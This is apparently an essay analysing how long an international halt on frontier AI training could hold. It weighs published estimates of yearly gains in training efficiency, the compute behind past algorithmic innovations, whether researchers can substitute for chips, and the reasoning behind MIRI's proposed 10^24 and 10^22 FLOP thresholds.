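A halt could end because governments were no longer willing to bear its burdens. A critic of Matthew Barnett's essay answered that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarian surveillance. This is a good reply to the fear of a police state, but it implies that the halt would end once enforcement became intolerable. Economic costs could end it sooner. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* predicts that Congress would repeal a construction ban under pressure from AI companies, their investors and people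 worried about China. A law that unpopular would have a much higher yearly chance of collapse than the 5% used earlier for an international agreement.

A halt of a few years may still be worth having. One participant in the exchange about personal computers thought that even one year would greatly improve humanity's chances, and worried that "you can't pause forever" would become an excuse for not pausing at all. Carlsmith expects the first years to be the most valuable, because safety researchers would solve the easiest problems first. He puts the yearly risk of death at about 0.75% for the average person and assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from other causes. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks reductions of that size are easy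 to achieve for years, though perhaps not for decades.

Carlsmith also describes a 2026 analysis in which Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom generally favours a delay of a few years at most, even when the initial risk from AI is very high, because people die while they wait for the benefits. This limit depends on how long a delay he thinks is worthwhile for those people, so it would be the same even if governments could enforce a halt for a century.

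## How fast training is becoming more efficient

Supporters and critics of a long halt often use different figures for the yearly improvement in training efficiency. Published estimates range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because researchers study different models and periods, and partly because some measure how fast developers copy a known capability while others measure how fast the best developers advance.

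### Measuring the rate

Researchers choose a level of capability, such as a test score, and find the smallest training run that had reached it by each date. If the first model to reach the score took 10^25 FLOP to train and another reached it a year later with 10^24, training efficiency improved tenfold in a year.

Estimating how fast training is becoming more efficient requires each model's training compute, test score and release date. Companies often keep the training compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a year or two, so researchers have all three facts for only a few models. Some draw a line through the models that reached each score with the least compute up to that point. Others assume a formula linking compute, date and capability, fit it to the data, and calculate the rate from the result.

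### Pre-training from 2012 to 2023

The threefold rate that much of the debate uses goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. They collected results for 231 language models and started from a known regularity in prediction errors:

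error = A / N^a + B / D^b

Here N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that each later model behaves as though its N and D were larger than they are, by factors that grow steadily every year. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, adding the growth rates of the two factors gives the growth rate of efficiency.

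The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold reduction a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The ten best of about 90 versions of the formula gave a similar median of 7.8 months. The 7.2-fold saving from the transformer also comes from this paper, with an interval of 3.3-fold to 46-fold.

Ho and his co-authors give reasons for caution. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. Developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Their estimate also leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model with examples, feedback and practice problems.

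### Scher's estimate for 2023 to 2025

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked at more recent models. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he listed the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The table shows six of these scores.

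| Score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

The median across all thresholds is 16-fold a year. Scher also calculated a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, choosing the weights himself and giving none to scores of 50 or more. The result was 57-fold a year, which he rounded to 60.

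The median deserves more trust than the weighted average. The 30,000-fold figure is a yearly rate extrapolated from less than seven months of data, and leaving out that threshold lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Scher forecast about a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and did better with 7.8×10^23 FLOP, an elevenfold saving. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index's tests and, by his estimate, cost about eleven times as much to run on them. Before post-training, the two models were about equally capable, so reasoning does not explain the whole saving.

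### Objections to Scher's estimate

A critic argued that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, were responsible for the high rates. The critic's reasoning was that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a large improvement. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought that removing two models had changed the average a lot.

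The critic also pointed out that the results vary widely, with rates for single thresholds ranging from 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold in one version of the analysis. Scher replied that he did not trust any particular number, but that even the lower results were mostly above the threefold rate he used to believe in.

Other objections concern the test scores. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions end up in training data. Both would make newer models look more efficient than they are. Scher accepted these as important limitations, but neither side estimated how much they matter.

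The hardest objection to settle is that a count of training compute leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they run. A model that thinks for longer can match a larger one, but it uses more compute each time. Scher answered that reasoning is a real improvement in method, as the transformer was. He also argued that running costs rarely matter for catastrophic risk, citing a paper in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic agreed that running costs would not matter if dangerous tasks were that cheap, but thought that today's models were far from that point and that these costs do matter on valuable tasks.

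In a halt, Scher's argument applies more strongly to a state than to a hobbyist. A hidden project with enough chips to train a model can usually run at least a few copies of it. A person with a handful of chips might be able to train a reasoning model but not to run it long enough to do much harm.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides were fairly close. The critic thought threefold was too low for copying a known capability. Scher and Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, each forecast the smallest training run that would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 29 September 2026. That model had taken about 3.8×10^24 FLOP a year earlier. Scher's central guess was 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold saving, and Shah's was 3×10^23, a nearly thirteenfold saving. Shah's 80% interval ran from about fourfold to 63-fold. He also expected the forecast to overstate real progress, for reasons like those above.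 The deadline has passed, but settling the forecasts requires a reliable compute estimate for the winning model and scores on the 2025 version of the index.

### Why the estimates can shift tenfold

In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the problem of short-lived tests gets a different treatment. The paper puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, C, and assumes that

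C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. They then calculated b for the other models and tracked its growth. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

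The answer depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a rate of about fourfold, and from Llama 3.1 alone about twentyfold. If extra compute helps less, more of the observed improvement must come from better methods. A more direct calculation in the paper's appendix, similar to Scher's, gives a median of about tenfold and a range from twofold to four hundredfold.

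Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 and described how fitting a trend to a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Continuing at that rate for a year would mean a 240-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

A statistical model in one of Ho's papers assumed that all companies have equally good methods and data at any given time, which is clearly false. If companies with better methods also tend to train larger models, for example, the calculation can attribute gains to the wrong cause. Parker Whitfill pointed out that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate, which Ho called a potentially devastating rebuttal. Ho's best guess is that efficiency, including gains in post-training, improves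 about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

Ho also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gain. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. He thinks better data explains much of the gain. Developers now filter their training text carefully, pay billions for specialised data, and train models on text that other models have written. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

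The MIT FutureTech study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that larger training runs explain another part of the efficiency gains. It compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM. According to Ho's review, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, all the improvements in the study together make training 2.2 times more efficient each year. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of that progress on a logarithmic scale. A cap on compute would prevent further gains from using such designs in ever larger runs.

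This evidence is suggestive but limited. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They also did not directly test better data or post-training. Ho thinks that data and scale both matter, but isn't sure that either fully explains the numbers.

### Estimates from 2026

Later publications mostly use lower figures than Scher's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year from a 2024 study, which matches the interval in the 2024 paper by Ho and his co-authors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold as a conservative figure and notes an estimate of sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar figures: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate from the price of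 using AI models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first describes pre-training, the second is an insider's guess and the third describes the cost of running models.

The newest estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which studies whether AI research could speed itself up. The estimate combines four figures. Half of the weight goes to the fall in the price of running open models, which is 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to figures for pre-training and image recognition, and to the roughly 1.1-fold a year that the MIT study attributes to improvements that help equally at every scale. Tadepalli leaves out Scher's results. His low rate is therefore only indirect evidence about training, and it doesn't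 contradict Scher's.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier of capability | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Matching a known capability, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× (forecast) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, one researcher's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
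| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mainly the cost of running models | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

### Which rate matters for a halt

Scher's results describe catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods and data would improve the best AI if compute stayed the same. Barnett's range of threefold to sixtyfold combines estimates of both.

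Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier in most cases. A follower knows that the goal is possible, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model. Scher points out that this may not hold if extra compute brings quickly shrinking gains at the frontier, because a better method there could then be worth an enormous amount of compute. This is hard to check because it would require knowing how well older methods would have performed in training runs that no one attempted.

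If a halt begins before anyone has trained a dangerous system, a hidden project has no such system to copy, and its progress depends mainly on the frontier rate. It could use catch-up methods to match the best existing models with less compute, but some of that saving would not help it surpass them. Ho notes that if the largest run so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its result with less compute but cannot produce a more capable model from another run of 10^25. The estimates closest to a frontier rate are the MIT study's 2.2-fold, the 2.7-fold for pre-training and the sixfold from the Llama comparison. A range of twofold to tenfold a year therefore seems fair while research continues freely, though the evidence doesn't rule out a higher rate.

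Catch-up progress matters once any developer has built a dangerous system, legally or not. It also matters under a plan like *AI 2040*, where a secret project could follow the legal companies at the faster catch-up rate if it obtained their models' answers. Carlsmith calculates how long it would take to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but he uses a rate close to the pre-training estimate. At Scher's median rate, an actor with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about ten months to catch up, compared with a little over two years at Carlsmith's rate.

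How the leader reached a capability also affects how quickly others can copy it. The critic in Scher's discussion suggested separate estimates for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If a company reached a dangerous capability mainly by using vast amounts of compute, others could probably reproduce it with far less soon afterwards. They would have less room to reduce the compute needed if the company had already used the most efficient methods.

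### The measurement that would narrow the range

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of his uncertainty about whether AI research could speed itself up, while knowing all five of his other inputs would remove 24%. He is mainly concerned with the cost of running AI, but people estimating the length of a halt have a similar problem.

The main weakness of the published estimates is that they compare models that companies trained with different methods, data and amounts of compute. Controlled experiments avoid this problem. METR (2026) used results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, to estimate that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. However, the models in the contest are far smaller than those a halt would restrict.

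Ho would like to see experiments like MIT's at larger scales, and estimates of progress in post-training. The most useful version for judging how long a halt could hold would be to train models with the methods of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, at several sizes up to about 10^24 FLOP, once with data written by stronger models and once without. The runs without that data would give an estimate of the frontier rate, and the difference between the two sets would show how much copying adds. At the MIRI team's assumed rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 32 H100s for a year, so a dozen of the largest runs would need about 400 chips for a year. A leading AI company could easily spare that many.

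## How much AI research would continue under a halt

Published rates of efficiency growth come from years of unrestricted research. If efficiency still tripled every year under a halt, a thousandfold gap would close in 6.3 years, compared with 17 years at the 50% annual growth that Rahman assumed. There is only indirect evidence about which rate is more realistic.

### How little compute past discoveries took

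*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), from MIRI, estimates how much compute researchers used to find the methods that developers now rely on. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the operations in all the training runs reported in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips for a short time.

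The table converts five of his estimates into H100s, assuming 10^15 operations a second for each chip.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP used | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into pieces for the model | 9×10^18 | 9 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | The design behind today's language models | 4×10^19 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps training stable | 1.4×10^20 | 2.4 hours |
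| FlashAttention (2022) | Does the transformer's main calculation faster | 6.2×10^20 | 11 hours |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a large model across many chips | Negligible | Needs about 50 H100s at once |

A quarter of the innovations used almost no compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a model.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods that researchers had developed would have been possible under a cap on compute. Limiting each team to the compute that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out about half, as would limiting each team to eight H100s. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically.

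His figures probably understate the compute the discoveries took. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that a paper built on, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. But the researchers had no reason to save compute, and some could probably have reached the same result with less.

The compute used for each innovation has also been rising about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than price-performance. If that continued to 2028, the typical innovation that needs training runs would take 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft. A cap would then exclude far more than half of such innovations. Researchers may be using more compute because the remaining ideas need it, or because they have it. If the ideas need it, the catalogue underestimates how much caps would restrict research.

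### Methods that pay off only at scale

Counting innovations gives a small improvement the same weight as the transformer. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025, Epoch AI) distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help models of any size, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or not at all until a model is large.

A team at the University of Chicago read the papers behind successive GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek models to see which methods developers kept. They then tested several of these methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights, about a ninth the size of the original. For each method, they measured how much more compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well without it. Three compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory and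 appears in many large models, saved no training compute at this size.

Josephson puts the gain from the transformer at 10- to 50-fold in large training runs. He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to compute-dependent advances. That share is a rough judgement, since his team tested only one small model and took the large-scale figures from other papers. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also suggests that most of the gains depended on compute. Its experiments on small models, combined with published estimates for better data and a few other methods, account for a 76-fold gain in efficiency, while Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

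A 76-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is about 48% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives the study's small-scale rate as 1.5-fold a year. This is the closest thing to a measurement behind the 50% rate, though it describes people who could train only tiny models while research was otherwise unrestricted.

A state with thousands of hidden chips could train much larger models. At the scale of 2023's training runs, the study's rate is a little over twofold a year. The project would still have to recognise a good method before using it, and a method that looks unremarkable in small trials may show its value only in a test that uses a lot of compute. The study therefore concludes that limits on compute would slow the discovery of methods as well as their use.

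US export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, yet the final training run of its V3 model took only 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Josephson attributes the difference to better methods, but notes that the most important of them work best at scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), his team's preprint, concludes that export controls may slow AI progress but cannot fully prevent it.

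The run was equivalent to 2,000 chips working for about eight weeks. A laboratory with 16 undeclared chips could not come close to that, but a state that has hidden 10,000 could easily do it. The need for compute therefore protects a halt mainly against firms and hobbyists.

Tom Davidson objects that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments near the size of the largest runs are possible now than ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal a compute-dependent method. If he is right, the most important experiments are large enough that the MIRI draft would force them into monitored sites.

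Developers may also have found methods that depend on large amounts of compute because they expected to have more of it every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a long limit might look for methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do. Barnett makes a similar point. Progress under a halt could then be faster than past results from small runs imply, and it would most help someone with few chips.

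### Whether researchers can replace chips

Economists usually treat AI research as a product of labour and compute. If researchers can easily substitute for chips, a project short of hardware can hire more people or run more AI systems. If the two are complements, adding researchers soon stops helping.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula:

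pace of progress = (0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is compute and L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, unlimited labour raises the pace only to 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. The last two columns apply the formula to a project that loses nine-tenths of its compute, and then to one that also loses nine-tenths of its researchers.

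| ρ | Top speed with unlimited researchers | Slowdown from a tenth of the compute | Further slowdown from a tenth of the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 5.5× | 1.8× |
| −0.4 | 6× | 4.1× | 2.4× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 3.6× | 2.8× |
| 0 | No limit | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| 0.5 | No limit | 2.3× | 4.3× |

The value of ρ enormously changes the effect of unlimited researchers, but it changes the effect of losing chips by only about a factor of two. The AI Futures Model's survey figure of 2.5 for a tenfold change in compute falls between the last two rows. The right-hand column matters for the design of a halt because controlling chips while leaving researchers free to work achieves most of the possible slowdown if labour and compute are complements, but less than half of it if they are substitutes.

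Estimates of ρ from other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and Forethought thinks AI research lies between −0.2 and 0. It argues that factory data are weak evidence about the effects of smarter workers or of experiments that need less compute as software improves. There is little direct evidence, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, a different paper with almost the same title as Forethought's, reports conflicting findings from data on just four AI companies.

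The return to research, meaning how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is also uncertain. Forethought estimates it from data on image recognition, adjusted for what those data leave out.

| Adjustment | Return |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too | 4 |
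| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers cannot move to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Good ideas get scarcer by 2030 | 1.2 |

The median result is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if the value is above 1, because better software supplies more AI researchers, and slows down if it is below 1. The range covers both outcomes, and several of the adjustments are guesses.

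The two lines of the table about hardware are the useful ones for a halt. They reduce the return from 4 to 1.7, so on this estimate freezing compute removes more than half of what a given research effort yields. The correction for hardware scale comes from comparing two studies of image recognition. The study that held performance fixed found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, and the other found that it doubled every nine.

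Forethought's median values also imply a β of 0.25 in the earlier equation for research progress. With that β, if efficiency were tripling each year when staff and compute both stopped growing, a thousandfold gain would take about 17 years, an average of 51% a year. Forethought's measure of software includes gains in what AI can do as well as in training efficiency, so good ideas for improving training efficiency alone would run out sooner than they would with a β of 0.25. Human researchers on frozen hardware would therefore probably need more than 17 years.

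### AI systems as researchers

MIRI's draft lets people keep using today's AI models, and a hidden project could run any model it had copied. The project's research effort would then depend on what these models can do.

AI companies have published some figures on their own use of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that, according to Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Google says its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running AI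 coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures measure how much companies use AI, not how much faster they make progress. The companies also rate themselves. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI now improves research enough to keep AI progress accelerating with constant staff and compute. In their calibration, an acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true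 figure is probably even lower.

The calibration is rough because it assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending. If frozen hardware lowered the return to research as much as Forethought's image-recognition comparison suggests, the threshold would be about 27% instead of 15%. But the benefit from each point has been rising, and two of the co-authors write in a note for METR (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

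Results from the NanoGPT speedrun are more reassuring. AI agents found easy improvements quickly but almost stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human researchers kept making progress. *Lossy self-improvement*, a researcher's post in the newsletter Interconnects, similarly predicts that more compute and more agents will bring more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

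Under a halt, legal developers could not train better models, so for them the loop from better AI to better research would stop. Everyone would still have the help of existing models. If that help really makes researchers four times as productive, the formula above gives research about twice as fast for a ρ of 0 and 1.8 times as fast for −0.4. At twice the pace, a thousandfold gain would take about eight and a half years instead of 17. A hidden project could also train improved models, although the AI models doing its research would compete with its experiments for the same few chips.

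The date of the halt matters here too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI reaches expert level in research at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If chips were the only limit, a project with a hundredth of that compute could still run tens of thousands. The shortage of people who can advance the field, which MIRI's argument relies on, would then no longer limit anyone.

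### What a research ban would add

The argument still has some force today. A ban would reduce both the number and quality of researchers, and quality seems to matter more.

Researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work, so on Forethought's median assumption, cutting their number tenfold only halves the pace of progress. The table shows a larger slowdown, 3.2-fold, for a ρ of 0. But Forethought also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. Though eight people's guesses are weak evidence, they suggest that a ban could slow progress considerably by keeping the few hundred people MIRI considers critical out of secret projects, even if many less able researchers carried on.

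A ban would also cut a secret project off from other people's discoveries. Of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five and the other twelve came from outside. Even five may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. If a secret project progressed at five-seventeenths of the normal rate on a logarithmic scale, a threefold yearly improvement would become 1.38-fold.

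This estimate is crude because it counts a minor adjustment and a major new design equally. DeepSeek might have found some of the twelve itself if nobody had published them, and it could learn from open literature while developing its own five. Still, 38% a year matches the lower rate implied by the AI 2040 estimate, and it suggests that most of a single developer's gains come from open publication. A ban on publishing alone might therefore achieve much of the effect, provided that discoveries did not leak.

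Barnett's catalogue also helps explain why Scher expects a ban to be hard to verify. The experiments in the original transformer paper ran on one machine, whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Inspectors who watch data centres would not notice the experiments for a similar paper, so they would have to rely on interviewing and tracking researchers.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that rules based on hardware would quickly become outdated if software advanced fast, and that authorities would need to monitor companies' research progress and test the systems they use internally. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests requiring companies to report what fraction of research contributions AI makes and how far training efficiency has improved. Such reports could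 work at declared sites, where inspectors could compare them with chip use, but a secret laboratory would not file them.

If AI systems could do research, inspectors at declared sites would also struggle to detect it, because running a model to look for better training methods uses the same chips in the same way as running it to write ordinary software. Someone would have to examine what users ask the models to do, or developers would have to make the models refuse to do AI research. Neither measure would help with a model whose weights are already public.

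## How much compute a dangerous system needs

Estimating how long a halt could hold requires knowing both how fast training becomes more efficient and how much compute a dangerous training run would need on the day the halt begins. Nobody knows the second figure. Published views range from 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about a day, to around 10^30. Each additional factor of ten in the compute needed lengthens a halt by 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually and by 5.7 years if it grows by 50% a year.

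### From a model's errors to its danger

AI companies use scaling laws to predict from smaller experiments how good a large model will be. These laws describe how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next word, falls as the training run grows. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why these laws cannot be used to predict when a model becomes dangerous. Researchers would first have to show which abilities go with a given loss, and the tests that might show this are often poor guides to how well a model does real work. The laws also apply only while methods and data stay fixed, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible during a halt, if research had really stopped.

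Deciding what to predict is also hard. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no test score corresponds to that ability.

In 2023 Epoch AI tried to bridge the gap with a method it called the Direct Approach. The method starts from the idea that an AI could transform the economy if its scientific writing were indistinguishable from an expert's:

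1. A scaling law gives the loss for any model size and amount of data. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
2. The rest measures how much each word gives the model away. The smaller it is, the more text a perfect judge must read to tell the model from a human.
3. Human judges need more text than a perfect one, by a factor that Epoch AI's staff put at about 53 in an internal poll.
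4. The staff also guessed how long the model would have to go undetected. Their 80% interval was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a typical scientific paper has about 5,600.
5. These figures fix the largest loss the model may have, and the scaling law then gives the compute.

The result is extremely sensitive to the guesses. Under the scaling law that Epoch AI used, halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much compute. Going from the poll's 15th percentile for the judges' factor (about 10) to its 85th (about 290) changes the requirement by nearly ten orders of magnitude. Epoch AI treated its results as a soft upper limit, because there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less compute than imitating human text, and it adjusted them towards 10^25 FLOP. Even after that adjustment, the judges' factor alone changes the requirement by about seven orders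 of magnitude.

With its default settings, Epoch AI's model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI. The spending, chip performance and efficiency that those settings imply for 2029 suggest that such a system would need very roughly 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP with the methods of 2023. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2023, the same system would now take about 4×10^28 to 4×10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI called its inputs "illustrative and highly speculative", and the exercise may be most useful for showing how little can be concluded from a scaling law.

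### Why MIRI chose 10^24 and 10^22

MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but developers only learn what a system can do after training it, when it may be too late. They can calculate the FLOP a training run will use beforehand, and inspectors can check that figure against the chips. MIRI compares setting the limit to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake.

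The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP was slightly below the compute used to train some strong models of the time, which MIRI did not yet consider dangerous. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI set the threshold for monitoring at 10^22 FLOP because models of that size had so far seemed innocuous and hobbyists would not reach it by accident.

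MIRI's gamble on the ceiling applies only to the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts. Inspectors would not allow newer methods in monitored runs, but nobody would check the methods in runs below 10^22 FLOP. MIRI is therefore also gambling that illicit research would not make a dangerous system possible with so little compute. If such research tripled efficiency every year, then after 4.2 years a run of 10^22 FLOP could achieve as much as a run of 10^24 FLOP with the original methods. If efficiency grew 50% a year, this would take 11.4 years. The authority could lower the threshold in the meantime, but only if it noticed the progress.

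Progress before the halt makes a fixed ceiling less restrictive in the same way. At a threefold yearly improvement, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with 10^24 FLOP after about 15 months, and gpt-oss-120B after about 18. At the 16-fold median that Scher found for catching up with known capabilities, matching either model would take about half a year. The draft appeared eleven months ago, so progress has probably closed much of the gap between the ceiling and those models.

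Other proposals put the line much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight designs, four of which ban runs above a certain size. MIRI's limit is the lowest, another is 10^25, and two are 10^27. Existing laws impose duties instead of bans, starting at 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. A commenter on MIRI's reasoning suspected that legislators had chosen their figures more for political feasibility than for safety.

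The choice of starting point also determines how many chips people could safely keep. Another commenter started from the largest recent training runs, which had caused no catastrophe. The commenter wanted an undeclared cluster to need about 50 years to reach that level, allowed for a tenfold gain in efficiency, and got a limit of 64 H100s instead of MIRI's 16. The MIRI team replied that the limits differed mostly because the commenter had started from 5×10^26 FLOP and the team from 10^24. At the team's own assumed chip speed, 64 H100s would need 25 years, not 50. The tenfold gain is the weaker assumption, because efficiency would improve that much in only 2.1 years if it tripled annually.

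### Estimates from the human brain

Some researchers estimate how much compute an AI would need from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. A brain that performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second would perform 10^24 in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Forethought uses 10^24 FLOP for the learning in a human lifetime, and Matthew Barnett estimates the same amount for human-level AI.

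In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes gives a lower estimate of the brain's speed, with 10^13 to 10^14 signals crossing its synapses each second. He treats 10^14 operations a second as a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI would need to run, which gives 10^23 FLOP over the same billion seconds. A commenter objected that only a small share of synapses is active at any moment and that graphics chips handle such sparse activity very differently from a brain, so one signal may take more than one operation.

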